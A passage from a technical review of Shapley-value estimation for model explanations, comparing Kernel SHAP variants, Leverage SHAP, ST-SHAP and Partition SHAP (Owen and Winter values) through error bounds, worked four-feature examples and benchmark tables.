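They then compared the two versions on one prediction from a census income dataset, running each 250 times and splitting the squared error into bias and variance. Variance made up most of the error for both. The original had almost no bias and far lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original.

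A second experiment put numbers on the difference. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets, 100 times each, and recorded how many samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error. The table gives these numbers relative to the fastest version:

| | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
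| Unbiased, with complements | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, with complements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Original" here means plain random sampling, without the library's enumeration.

Replacing Â with its exact value makes the result much worse because the errors in Â and b̂ are related. If a feature appears by chance in too many high-output coalitions, both reflect it, and dividing one by the other cancels much of the error. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by showing that many Shapley estimators have the same leading error term except for the approximation to v that they implicitly subtract before averaging. The unbiased version subtracts nothing, so its variance depends on the full size of the outputs. The original subtracts an additive fit, so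 only what that fit misses adds noise. For a purely additive v, the original is exact as soon as the sample determines all the coefficients, while the unbiased version still varies from sample to sample.

### The central limit theorem for Kernel SHAP

Covert and Lee observed that the variance of the original version fell in proportion to 1/n but could not prove it. Mayer and Wüthrich did, for any v that is not purely additive:

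√n × (estimated scores − exact scores) → Normal(0, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹)

The constraint eliminates one feature, so the theorem describes the other d − 1 scores, and the last score is the total minus the others. The matrix J is the average of z zᵀ after that elimination and depends only on d. The matrix I is the same average with each coalition weighted by its squared residual, where the residual is v(S) minus the sum of the exact scores of the features in S. In the example, the residual of {A, C} is 3 − 8 = −5. An analyst can estimate both matrices from the coalitions already evaluated.

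Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on the four-feature function they also used for orderings, and it again matched the observed scatter closely. But that function has only 14 coalitions, so even the smallest sample, with 256 draws, repeated them many times. In ordinary use, the sample covers a tiny fraction of the coalitions. Liu and colleagues show that the leading error term already approximates the error well in that setting, when the number of draws is of order d times a power of log d, far below 2^d.

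Both results assume independent draws, but the library enumerates some layers completely, so the formula does not apply directly to its output. Covert and Lee address this by comparing several smaller runs, an approach that belongs with the methods for choosing a sample size.

### Why complements help

Covert and Lee proved that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement reduces the variance of the unbiased version, at the same number of evaluations, whenever the value function meets a certain condition. They could show only that a weaker form of this condition holds for every value function. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) gives a condition that is easier to check. Pairing lowers the mean squared error of the unbiased version if v(S) × v(complement of S) is positive on average, which is always true for a model that outputs probabilities.

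As with orderings, pairing can make the estimates worse. If the output for a coalition is always exactly the negative of the output for its complement, evaluating the complement adds no information.

For the original version, Mayer and Wüthrich proved that n pairs never have a higher variance than n single coalitions. That comparison is generous to pairing, because a pair costs two evaluations. At equal cost, the outcome depends on the residuals. If a coalition and its complement both fall short of the sum of their scores, their errors push the estimates in opposite directions and largely cancel. This is true of all seven pairs in the example. Applying the central limit theorem to it gives these variances, which have to be divided by the number of pairs:

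| Large-sample variance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent coalitions | 15.7 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| One coalition and its complement | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Pairing cuts the variance by a factor of six to eight.

As with orderings, pairing gives exact scores when no interaction involves more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich show that any d − 1 pairs are then enough, as long as the regression on them has a unique solution. Including the empty and full coalitions, this takes 2d evaluations.

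*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) gives a more general reason why pairing works. Its method, also called PolySHAP, adds interaction terms to the regression. A second-order fit has a coefficient for each feature and one for each pair of features, and a pair's coefficient counts only when both features are present. After fitting, PolySHAP splits each interaction coefficient equally among its features, as the axioms split the effects in the four-feature example.

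They proved that Kernel SHAP with complements returns exactly the same scores as second-order PolySHAP fitted to the same coalitions, as long as there are enough coalitions to fit both. Pairing therefore accounts for all two-feature interactions without estimating any of them. With twenty features, this avoids fitting 190 extra coefficients. The result holds for every value function, including those with higher-order interactions, where neither method is exact.

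This also means that adding two-feature terms to a paired regression does not improve its estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on 15 tabular, image, text and synthetic problems with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 inputs for each. When they sampled coalitions together with their complements, accuracy improved only if they added three-feature terms. These terms gave the best results on several datasets with up to 30 features, but their number grows quickly with the number of features. A full third-order fit for 60 features has 36,050 coefficients, more than the largest budget tested, 20,000 evaluations. With 60 features or more, PolySHAP could include only some of the three-feature terms, and the gains were modest.

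Even with pairing, errors in Kernel SHAP can spread to unrelated features. Mayer and Wüthrich give a five-feature function in which the first two features interact only with each other. Permutation sampling gets the exact scores for these two features from one ordering and its reverse. Paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random draws gave the first feature a score of −0.859 instead of −0.815, because noise from the other three features affected it through the regression.

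### Filling the layers in order

Kelodjou and colleagues attribute the instability of Kernel SHAP mainly to the point at which the library stops completing layers and samples from all the remaining ones. Their variant, ST-SHAP, keeps filling layers in order for as long as the budget allows and samples at random only within the first layer it cannot complete. In the example with 15 features and 1,200 evaluations, ST-SHAP completes the third layer and draws just 50 coalitions from the fourth, while the library draws 960 from five layers. If the budget is exactly enough to complete a layer, ST-SHAP does no random sampling, so every rerun gives the same scores.

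They tested both methods on eight datasets with 12 to 57 features and several types of model. For each model, they explained ten inputs 20 times each and kept the four features with the strongest scores each time. They measured stability by dividing the number of features that all 20 runs selected by the number that at least one run selected. A value of 1 means every run chose the same four. For one input from a dataset of dry beans, the library's version scored 0.74 with a budget of 200. ST-SHAP necessarily scored 1 at every complete layer, and was generally more stable than the library's version between layers.

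The number of evaluations needed to complete the layers grows quickly. On the Boston housing data, which has 13 features, completing the first layer takes 26 evaluations, the first two take 182, and the first three take 754. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the first three take 61,826.

Stability matters less than how close the scores are to the exact Shapley values. Kelodjou and colleagues compared scores from the first layer alone with exact ones on five datasets. They conclude that the rankings are almost the same, which seems too strong. On the Boston data, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was between 0.91 and 0.96. For a random forest on credit card data it was 0.64, so about 18 percent of feature pairs were in the wrong order. For the same model, the first-layer scores explained on average only 2 percent of the variation in the exact scores.

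As the four-feature example shows, such errors arise because the first layer contains no coalitions of intermediate size, so it cannot correctly measure interactions of order three or higher. Using ST-SHAP with complete layers removes variance but introduces bias.

### Drawing every size equally often

Musco and Witter changed the sampling probabilities instead. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression, which is reasonable but not optimal. The leverage score is a standard statistical measure of how much a row of data matters to a regression. A row has high leverage if it has a large weight or differs from the others in a way that helps determine the coefficients.

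Leverage scores normally take as long to compute as the full regression. Musco and Witter found that in this regression, the leverage of a coalition is simply one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. Small and large coalitions have more weight, but those that split the features evenly give more information about how the scores differ, and the two effects cancel. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. In the four-feature example, the probabilities for sizes 1 to 3 change from 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 to 1/3 each. With twenty features, the share of sizes 1 and 19 falls from 30 percent to under 11 percent. The regression weights correct for the change, so the target stays the same.

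Their method, Leverage SHAP, combines this with complements and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. They compared it with the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP on eight datasets, using boosted trees with a maximum depth of four so they could calculate exact scores even with many features. Each comparison used 100 runs, with budgets from 5 to 160 times the number of features. On average, Leverage SHAP's squared error was half the library's.

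Results varied a good deal around that average. On the California housing data, which has eight features, the error was between 5 and 9 percent of the library's at budgets too small for an exact calculation. On the four datasets with the most features, it was between 49 and 75 percent. Halving the squared error is also equivalent to only doubling the budget, and it reduces a typical error by about 30 percent.

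Pairing each coalition with its complement matters more than the choice of coalition sizes. On the Adult income data, with 12 features and a budget of 120, the average relative squared error was 0.060 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.010 for the library's version and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. Without complements, Leverage SHAP had an error of 0.043, about four times the library's error.

### What the error bounds guarantee

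The central limit theorem describes what happens as the sample grows, and does not say how many evaluations are enough for a given accuracy. Leverage SHAP comes with a guarantee that does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of its fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, provided the number of evaluations is of order

d × log(d/δ) + d/(ε × δ)

For fixed ε and δ, the number of coalitions needed grows slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee covers the version that draws a random number of coalitions of each size, whereas the released code fixes those numbers in advance. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for the released code too, but have not proved it.

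Tyler Chen and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to Kernel SHAP itself in 2025, according to Musco and Witter. Li and colleagues then sharpened the bound for the unbiased version. If the output never exceeds M in absolute value, they need at most

4 × d × κ × M² × ln(2/δ) / ε²

evaluations to keep the total error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Total error here means the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all the scores. The factor κ depends on d but always stays below 10. For twenty features, outputs between −1 and 1, a total error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 182,000 evaluations, roughly a sixth of an exact calculation. Like the Hoeffding bound for orderings, it has to allow for the worst possible model. It also applies to the version that did much worse in Covert and Lee's experiments, and not to the one people use.

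The guarantee for Leverage SHAP limits the error of the regression fit, which is not the quantity a user cares about. An additive model can fit v almost as well as the best one and still have noticeably different coefficients. Musco and Witter derive a limit on the scores themselves:

sum of squared errors of the scores ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared exact scores

The factor γ is the squared error left by the best additive fit, divided by the part of v that the fit explains after each feature's equal share of the total is subtracted. It is large for models with strong interactions. Its median was between 0.14 and 0.40 on four datasets small enough for γ to be calculated, and it is about 4.6 in the four-feature example.

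Even this bound is of little use for checking rankings. The closest scores in the example are 1 apart, so a sum of squared errors below 0.5 would guarantee the right order. The squared exact scores add up to 39, which makes the bound on the sum of squared errors about 178 × ε, so ε would have to be below 0.0028. At 95 percent confidence, the term d/(ε × δ) is then about 28,500 evaluations, before a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify, although the example has only 16 coalitions. To judge whether the top two features in a particular explanation are in the right order, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their scores, which none of these bounds provides.

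## Partition SHAP: splitting credit down a tree of features

Partition SHAP arranges the features in a tree of nested groups. It divides credit for the prediction between the largest groups first, then between the groups inside them, and so on down to single features. While it divides credit in one part of the tree, it includes or leaves out each group elsewhere as a unit, so it needs only a fraction of the 2^d coalitions of d features. It can often evaluate all the coalitions it needs, and when it does, it has no sampling error, unlike permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP. But even exact scores depend on the tree and usually differ from the Shapley values.

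### Owen values and Winter values

Guillermo Owen proposed the underlying rule in 1977 for games in which some players have already formed groups. The groups arrive in random order, and all members of one group arrive in random order before the next group starts. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orderings. With groups {A, B} and {C, D} in the four-feature example, eight of the 24 orderings keep both groups together.

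Suppose there are m groups, and feature i belongs to a group G with g members. The Owen value in subset form is

φᵢ = Σ over H, Σ over S of ( h! (m − h − 1)! / m! ) × ( s! (g − s − 1)! / g! ) × ( v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) )

where H is any collection of h other groups and S is any set of s features from G without i. The weights are those of the Shapley formula, applied once to the groups and once to the members of G.

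*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists the five axioms that together determine this rule. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value. Two weaker requirements replace symmetry: interchangeable features in the same group get equal scores, and interchangeable groups get equal totals. Interchangeable features in different groups can therefore get different scores.

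Eyal Winter extended the rule in 1989 to groups within groups. Winter's example was trade, with free-trade areas made up of countries, which are made up of states, and so on. The extended rule uses only orderings that keep every group together at every level.

The SHAP documentation describes the output of Partition SHAP as Owen values. In *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) argues that it is instead a special case of the Winter value, because an Owen value has one level of groups and a partition tree usually has several. Fulop has since contributed code to the library, and a newer SHAP notebook, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, uses the term "Winter values" for the nested case.

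The extra levels change the scores. With groups {A, B, C} and {D}, the Owen value splits the 6-point effect equally among A, B and C. The scores for A, B, C and D are then 5, 2, 3 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. Adding an inner group {A, B} gives half of the effect to C and a quarter each to A and B, so the scores become 4.5, 1.5, 4 and 1.

### The recursion

Each node of the partition tree splits into two children, L and R. The method visits a node in a particular context Q, meaning the set of features outside the node that are present at that moment. It then takes four steps:

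1. Evaluate v(Q ∪ L) and v(Q ∪ R). The values of v(Q) and v(Q ∪ L ∪ R) are already known from the level above.
2. Calculate what L adds with its sibling absent, v(Q ∪ L) − v(Q), and with its sibling present, v(Q ∪ L ∪ R) − v(Q ∪ R). The average of the two is L's credit in this context. Do the same for R.
3. Descend into L twice, once in context Q and once in context Q ∪ R, giving each visit half the weight. Do the same for R.
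4. On reaching a single feature, add its contribution, times the weight, to its score.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a single formula. For a feature i in L,

score of i at (Q, node) = ½ × score of i at (Q, L) + ½ × score of i at (Q ∪ R, L)

They knew of no published source for the formula, so they derived it from Owen's definition.

Take the tree (AB)(CD). At the root, v is 3 for {A, B}, 2 for {C, D} and 11 for all four features. The group {A, B} adds 3 without the other group and 9 with it, so its credit is 6. The group {C, D} adds 2 or 8, so its credit is 5. Splitting each group in both contexts gives:

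| Group | Other group | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | absent | A: 3 | B: 0 |
| {A, B} | present | A: 6 | B: 3 |
| {C, D} | absent | C: 1 | D: 1 |
| {C, D} | present | C: 7 | D: 1 |

For instance, A gets 6 in the second row because, with C and D present, it adds 3 without B and 9 with B. Averaging the two rows for each group gives scores of 4.5, 1.5, 4 and 1. The calculation evaluates 12 coalitions and skips the four that split both groups, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

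### What a complete run costs

A balanced tree has 2^k nodes at depth k, and the method splits each of them in 2^k contexts, with two evaluations per split. Adding the empty and full coalitions, the total is (2d² + 4)/3 when d is a power of two:

| Features | Evaluations with a balanced tree | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |
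| 64 | 2,732 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Rashid and colleagues describe the cost as exponential, of order 4 to the power of the tree's depth, while SHAP describes it as quadratic in the number of features. The two agree for a balanced tree, because d features give a depth of log₂ d, and 4 to the power of log₂ d is d².

The saving depends on how balanced the tree is. In the most lopsided tree, which splits off one feature at a time, the number of contexts doubles at every level and a complete run takes all 2^d evaluations. The tree ((AB)C)D needs 16 evaluations, as many as computing the exact Shapley values, and still returns 4.5, 1.5, 4 and 1. Clustering algorithms do not guarantee a balanced tree, so it helps to check the tree's depth before assuming that the number of evaluations will be quadratic in d.

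### How the tree changes the scores

With the tree, the background rows and the model all fixed, a complete run involves no random draw and returns the same scores every time. A different tree can give different scores:

| Tree | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (AB)(CD) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| (AC)(BD) | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (AD)(BC) | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
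| Shapley value | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The second tree ranks B above C, although C has the higher Shapley value.

All the differences come from the 6-point effect. Partition SHAP halves an effect at every node that separates the features involved in it, so with three features, one gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The tree determines which feature gets half. Each of A, B and C gets half in one of the three trees, so the average over the trees equals the Shapley value. More generally, randomly shuffling the features over the leaves many times and averaging the resulting scores estimates the Shapley value, with sampling error.

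An effect that involves two features is halved exactly once, at the node that separates them. Partition SHAP therefore returns exact Shapley values, whatever the binary tree, for any model without interactions of order three or higher. The documentation states this only for linear models. One ordering and its reverse also give exact values under the same condition, with only 2d evaluations. In models with higher-order interactions, Partition SHAP values generally differ from Shapley values, though errors from separate effects can cancel. A flat tree, with all the features as children of the root, gives exact values for these models too, but it is no longer binary and needs 2^d evaluations again.

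Fulop compared the two on a boosted-tree model of California house prices with eight features and found them close for most of 100 predictions. This may be because interactions of order three or higher were weak in that model. SHAP's notebook gives a less likely explanation, that a feature's contributions with all other features masked and with none masked bound its score. These bounds don't hold in general. In the three-feature model whose output is 0, 1, 1 and 2 with zero, one, two and three features present, both contributions are 1, but each Shapley value is 2/3.

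### Stopping early

A complete run is impractical for large inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and even a balanced tree would require about 1.7 billion evaluations. Partition SHAP therefore usually stops partway down the tree, and how it distributes the remaining credit affects the scores.

In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default budget is 500 evaluations, including the empty and full coalitions, which is enough for a balanced tree with 16 features but not for one with 32. The program keeps a queue of groups to split, each in a particular context, and first splits the group with the largest product of absolute change in output and weight. When the budget runs out, the program divides the credit of each group still in the queue equally among that group's features.

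For the tree (AB)(CD), the scores develop like this:

| Evaluations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 12 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

With four evaluations, the program has computed only the group totals, so each member gets half of its group's total. With eight, C ranks above A because the program has split {C, D} in the context that most affects C's score but has not yet split {A, B} in both of its contexts. The scores add up to 11 in every row.

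Equal division can give credit to a feature the model ignores, so early stopping breaks the null player axiom. Early stopping can also miss important features. If one feature raises the output by 5 and the other feature in its group lowers it by 5, the group's change is zero. The group then goes to the back of the queue, and both features may end up with a score of zero. For a model with several outputs, the program ranks each group by its largest change across the outputs being explained. Explaining more classes can therefore change how the program allocates its budget, which can change the scores for the class of interest.

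The program uses random numbers only to break ties between groups with equal priority. They can affect the scores only if the budget runs out partway through a set of tied groups.

An analyst can check how much credit remains undivided by looking at hierarchical_values, an array the explainer also returns, which holds the credit assigned directly to each node. With the default settings, nonzero values for groups mean that the program did not finish splitting them. Users can also stop the splitting at a chosen group by giving it a negative distance in the tree. This makes sense if the group is the natural unit, such as the columns that encode one categorical variable.

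### Using one context instead of two

The fixed_context option saves evaluations by descending the tree in only one context, with siblings always absent (0) or always present (1). A complete run then takes 2d evaluations. By default, Partition SHAP uses both contexts.

With one context, the children's contributions no longer add up to the group's credit. The difference is the interaction between them,

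v(Q ∪ L ∪ R) − v(Q ∪ L) − v(Q ∪ R) + v(Q)

The program adds this amount to the group's credit if siblings are absent, or subtracts it if they are present, and spreads the correction equally over all the features in the group. With the tree (AB)(CD), this gives:

| Context | Evaluations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings absent | 8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Siblings present | 8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
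| Both | 12 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

The interaction at the root is the 6-point effect, and D receives a quarter of the correction although it is not involved in that effect. With siblings present, D gets a negative score.

### Whether all explainers agree with an unlimited budget

An older SHAP notebook, *Partition explainer*, states that the Exact, Permutation and Partition explainers all give the same answer if max_evals is infinite. If so, they differ only in how they approximate the scores when max_evals is finite.

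The claim holds if all three explainers use the same tree. They do in the notebook, because the tree belongs to the masker, the object that fills in masked features, and the notebook's masker has a clustering. According to an older copy of SHAP's *_exact.py*, if there is a clustering, the Exact explainer evaluates only the coalitions that fit the tree and returns Winter values. Otherwise, it enumerates all coalitions and returns ordinary Shapley values. In the example, it would return 4.5, 1.5, 4 and 1 with the tree (AB)(CD) and 5, 2, 3 and 1 without a tree.

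Users can easily compute two different quantities without noticing. *Simple California Demo 2.0* passes the same plain table of data to the Exact and Partition explainers. The Exact explainer's scores match the values for a flat tree, which are the Shapley values, while the Partition explainer's scores match those for a binary tree. A comparison of explainers therefore has to state which masker each one used. If the scores still differ at a large budget, the tree may be the cause rather than an error in either method.

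According to the same older notebook, Partition SHAP is the library's default for text and images but not for tables because it often leaves credit on groups of features. That is reasonable for a run of words or a patch of pixels, but less so for columns that happen to be in the same cluster. The other explainers can follow a tree without leaving credit on groups.

### Where the tree comes from

For tables, the library clusters the columns of the background data. The SHAP documentation gives correlation distance as the default and recommends it in most cases, but users can choose another distance or supply their own clustering. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation, so two columns with a correlation near −1 end up far apart even though they are strongly related.

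For text, the masker clusters the tokens (words or parts of words) of each string it receives, so every text has its own tree. For images, the default tree does not depend on the content. It divides the image in half along its longer side, then divides each half in the same way, down to single pixels.

Building the tree from data brings back the variation that the recursion avoids. Different background rows give slightly different correlations, which can change which columns merge first. A correlation of 0.4 estimated from 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.08, so 100 rows are too few to distinguish it reliably from a correlation of 0.45. If each of the three trees in the example were equally likely, the scores of A, B and C would each have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The scores would jump between a few values instead of varying smoothly, and raising max_evals would not reduce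 this variation. Saving the clustering and reusing it for every run removes this source of variation, though new background rows would still change v itself.

Anyone who supplies a tree should pass it to the masker. The Partition explainer's documentation describes a `partition_tree` argument, but the constructor does not list it, and the older code takes the tree only from the masker. *Simple California Demo 2.0* passes two custom trees to the explainer through `partition_tree`, so its results for those trees may come from the default clustering.

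SHAP 0.48.0, released in June 2025, added a separate CoalitionExplainer for trees whose nodes can have more than two children. It is based on Fulop's work and accepts any nested grouping, such as latitude and longitude under "location". A node with K children needs on the order of 2^K evaluations. In the notebook, Partition SHAP took 4.9 seconds to explain 100 California predictions, or 2.1 seconds with the tree prepared in advance. CoalitionExplainer took 5.0 seconds with the same binary tree and 24.8 seconds with a flat one. The Exact explainer took 10.1 seconds.

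### Better trees for images

The default image tree often cuts through objects, and every extra cut uses up some of the evaluation budget. Two methods from 2026 replace it with a tree that depends on the image.

ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, builds its tree by starting from single pixels and repeatedly merging two neighboring regions. It picks the pair whose merged region has the lowest product of squared color range, area and the square root of the perimeter. This favors compact regions of similar color and keeps the tree roughly balanced. ShapBPT then recurses down the tree as Partition SHAP does, splitting the regions with the most credit first.

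They tested it on seven image tasks with between 274 and 621 images each, including object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. The comparison covered the default tree with the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, as well as several other methods. The measures were how quickly the model's output recovers as the highest-scoring pixels are added, how quickly it falls as they are removed, and how well those pixels overlap with the labeled object. ShapBPT did consistently better than the default tree. In a separate study, 20 people each ranked four explanations for four images:

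| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM (uses the network's gradients) | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME (uses a fixed segmentation) | 10% | 2.56 |
| Default Partition SHAP tree | 6% | 3.24 |

None of this measures how close the scores are to Shapley values. An explanation that outlines the object scores well on overlap even if the model relies on the background, and people may also prefer it for its clean outline. One of the seven tasks avoids this problem by using an artificial model that outputs the share of the object's pixels that are present. This model has no interactions, so every tree has the same target, and any difference between trees comes from stopping early. A tree that follows the object's outline needs fewer splits to separate the object from the background, which helps when the budget is limited.

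Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, build the tree partly from the model's responses. O-Shap finds initial segments with an edge detector, then merges neighboring segments if the model gives similar outputs for each one alone. This is meant to make the levels consistent, so that if the model recognizes a dog in a small segment, it also recognizes one in the larger segment that contains it. Their proof that O-Shap achieves this assumes that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts, which may not hold for a model with interactions. Retraining the model can also change the tree, so the scores may change because of both the new model and the new tree.

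On the ImageNet-S50 dataset with a ResNet50 classifier, O-Shap had an average overlap with the labeled object of 0.338, against 0.278 for the next best method, which Zhou and colleagues call SHAP. On a measure based on bounding boxes it did worse, with 0.471 against 0.615. It took 2.5 seconds per image, against 3.7 for SHAP and 0.5 for h-SHAP, another hierarchical method. These results are little evidence about the default tree, which was left out of the comparison and appears only in example heatmaps. The SHAP baseline must itself have been an approximation, because its running time rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 seconds as the number of pixels grew 64-fold, although Zhou and colleagues describe that time as exponential in the number of pixels.

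### Correlated features: the case for and against a tree

The best argument for using a tree is that it can stop a duplicated feature from changing how credit is split. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features X and Y are both present and 0 otherwise, so each gets a score of ½. Now suppose the data contain a second copy of X, and the model outputs 1 if Y and at least one copy are present. The Shapley value of Y rises to 2/3 and each copy gets 1/6, so the total credit for X falls by a third just because it appears in two columns. If the tree groups the copies, Y still gets ½ and each copy gets ¼. Fulop uses an example with the same scores and argues that the grouped version better reflects how the model works.

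The SHAP documentation makes a similar point about correlated features in general. The total credit for a group of features does not depend on how the model behaves when only some of them are masked. This matters because masking one of two closely correlated features can create an input unlike any real case, such as a house with many bedrooms and few rooms. A complete run with both contexts also gives zero credit to any feature the model never uses, which the conditional approach to masking does not guarantee.

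Fulop also tested whether a tree helps against deliberate deception. In 2020, Slack and colleagues published an attack that hides a biased model behind code that detects the unrealistic inputs explainers create and gives harmless answers to them. On data about criminal defendants, Kernel SHAP failed to reveal that a model relied entirely on race, while Partition SHAP still gave race a high score. Fulop cautions that the test covers only one attack. An attacker who knew the tree could presumably train the detector on the inputs that Partition SHAP creates.

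The protection applies only to group totals. To divide credit within a group, the method has to mask some members and keep others, which again creates implausible inputs. Grouping two correlated columns therefore doesn't help a user find out which one the model relies on.

Correlation also describes the data rather than the model. Two correlated columns may play unrelated roles in a prediction, while columns that interact strongly may be uncorrelated and so be far apart in the tree. A binary tree also imposes a hierarchy even where none exists. With three copies of the same column, two will share a branch and the third will be on its own, so one copy can get twice the credit of each of the others. CoalitionExplainer avoids this by putting all three directly under one node.

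Whoever produces the scores can also influence them by choosing the tree. In the example, B's score is 3 with one tree and 1.5 with the other two, and each score is correct for the tree used. A reader cannot interpret the scores without knowing which tree was used and why.

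## How the three compare at the same computing cost

Comparing the three methods requires a stated target and a common unit of computation, which here is the coalition evaluation. Counting draws would be misleading because, with d features, an ordering and its reverse take 2d evaluations, while a coalition and its complement take two. Comparing the methods at their default settings would also be misleading. With twenty features, the SHAP library's default for permutation sampling is 500 evaluations, while the recommended number for Kernel SHAP is 2,088, about four times as many.

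Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate Shapley values. A complete run of Partition SHAP computes the Winter values for its tree exactly, so its scores are in error only when read as Shapley values. Many people read them that way, so the errors below are distances from the Shapley value for all three methods.

### The four-feature example

| Method | Evaluations | Total squared error | Error left at any budget |
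|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, one ordering and its reverse | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP, all coalitions of sizes one and three | 10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Partition SHAP, complete run on (AB)(CD) | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exact calculation | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The total squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the exact scores of 5, 2, 3 and 1. A permutation pair has an error of 6 whichever feature ends up in the middle. A second pair halves the average error to 3 and brings the total to 14 evaluations. A third would bring the total to 20, more than the exact calculation needs. Partition SHAP has an error of 1.5 for all three balanced trees, and more evaluations would not remove it.

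The budgets in the table are close but not equal. At exactly eight evaluations, Partition SHAP has to stop early and has an error of about 2.6. Kernel SHAP can do much worse, with an error of 12 in the earlier run that returned 6, 3, 4 and −2. Kernel SHAP's good result in the table comes from evaluating a complete layer, which here takes only two more evaluations.

A single invented game illustrates the mechanisms but is not enough to rank the methods. Without the 6-point effect, for example, permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP would both give exact scores after eight evaluations, and Partition SHAP would do so after a complete run of twelve.

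### The same evaluations, used differently

When each coalition S is paired with its complement, permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate the scores from the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, show that Shapley values depend only on these differences. The sum of the two outputs doesn't affect any score, and pairing removes it from the estimate. After evaluating the empty and full coalitions, either method gets d − 1 differences from 2(d − 1) further evaluations.

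Permutation sampling with one ordering and its reverse gives the same scores as Kernel SHAP fitted to one particular sample of coalitions. The two orderings take their differences from a nested chain of coalitions and their complements. For the ordering A, B, C, D, the chain is {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. If Kernel SHAP drew these three coalitions and their complements, its equations would be A = 6, A + B = 6 and D = 1. With a total of 11, the solution is A = 6, B = 0, C = 4 and D = 1, which permutation sampling also returns.

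The methods start to differ as the number of evaluations grows. Permutation sampling solves each chain separately and averages the solutions. Kernel SHAP fits all the coalitions together, so every evaluation contributes to every score. In the example, the variances of the four scores add up to 6 for one pair of orderings and 9.2 for one pair of coalitions. But a pair of orderings takes six new evaluations and a pair of coalitions only two, so in large samples Kernel SHAP has about half the total variance for the same number of evaluations.

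### Variance per draw and per evaluation

Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired permutation sampling, which draws each ordering with its reverse, and paired Kernel SHAP, which draws each coalition with its complement. Their first test had four features with weights −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2, and v(S) = exp(sum of the weights of the features in S) − 1. The variances of the four scores from a single pair added up to 0.00151 for Kernel SHAP and 0.00165 for permutation sampling, and Mayer and Wüthrich judged the two methods roughly equally good.

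However, the Kernel SHAP total of 0.00151 covers only three features, while the permutation sampling total of 0.00165 covers all four. The theorem for Kernel SHAP leaves out the last feature because its score follows from the others. Recalculating both totals from the value function with all four features gives about 0.0022 for Kernel SHAP and 0.0016 for permutation sampling. Permutation sampling therefore has the lower variance per draw, as in the running example. Kernel SHAP has the lower variance per evaluation, because it uses two evaluations per draw and permutation sampling uses eight.

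Mayer and Wüthrich's second test had ten features, with weights drawn once from a normal distribution. This time permutation sampling had clearly lower variance per draw. However, each of its draws takes 2d evaluations, or 20 with ten features, while a Kernel SHAP draw takes 2. When Mayer and Wüthrich multiplied each variance by the number of evaluations per draw, Kernel SHAP had the lower result. With ten features, permutation sampling would need less than a tenth of Kernel SHAP's variance per draw to be more stable for the same number of evaluations.

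Both tests used one family of functions and a version of Kernel SHAP that draws all its coalitions at random. The SHAP library's version evaluates every coalition in some layers, which usually improves the estimates. Sarpong and Commey also describe kernel regression as the more sample-efficient method, but only for "well-conditioned value functions".

### Benchmarks on trained models

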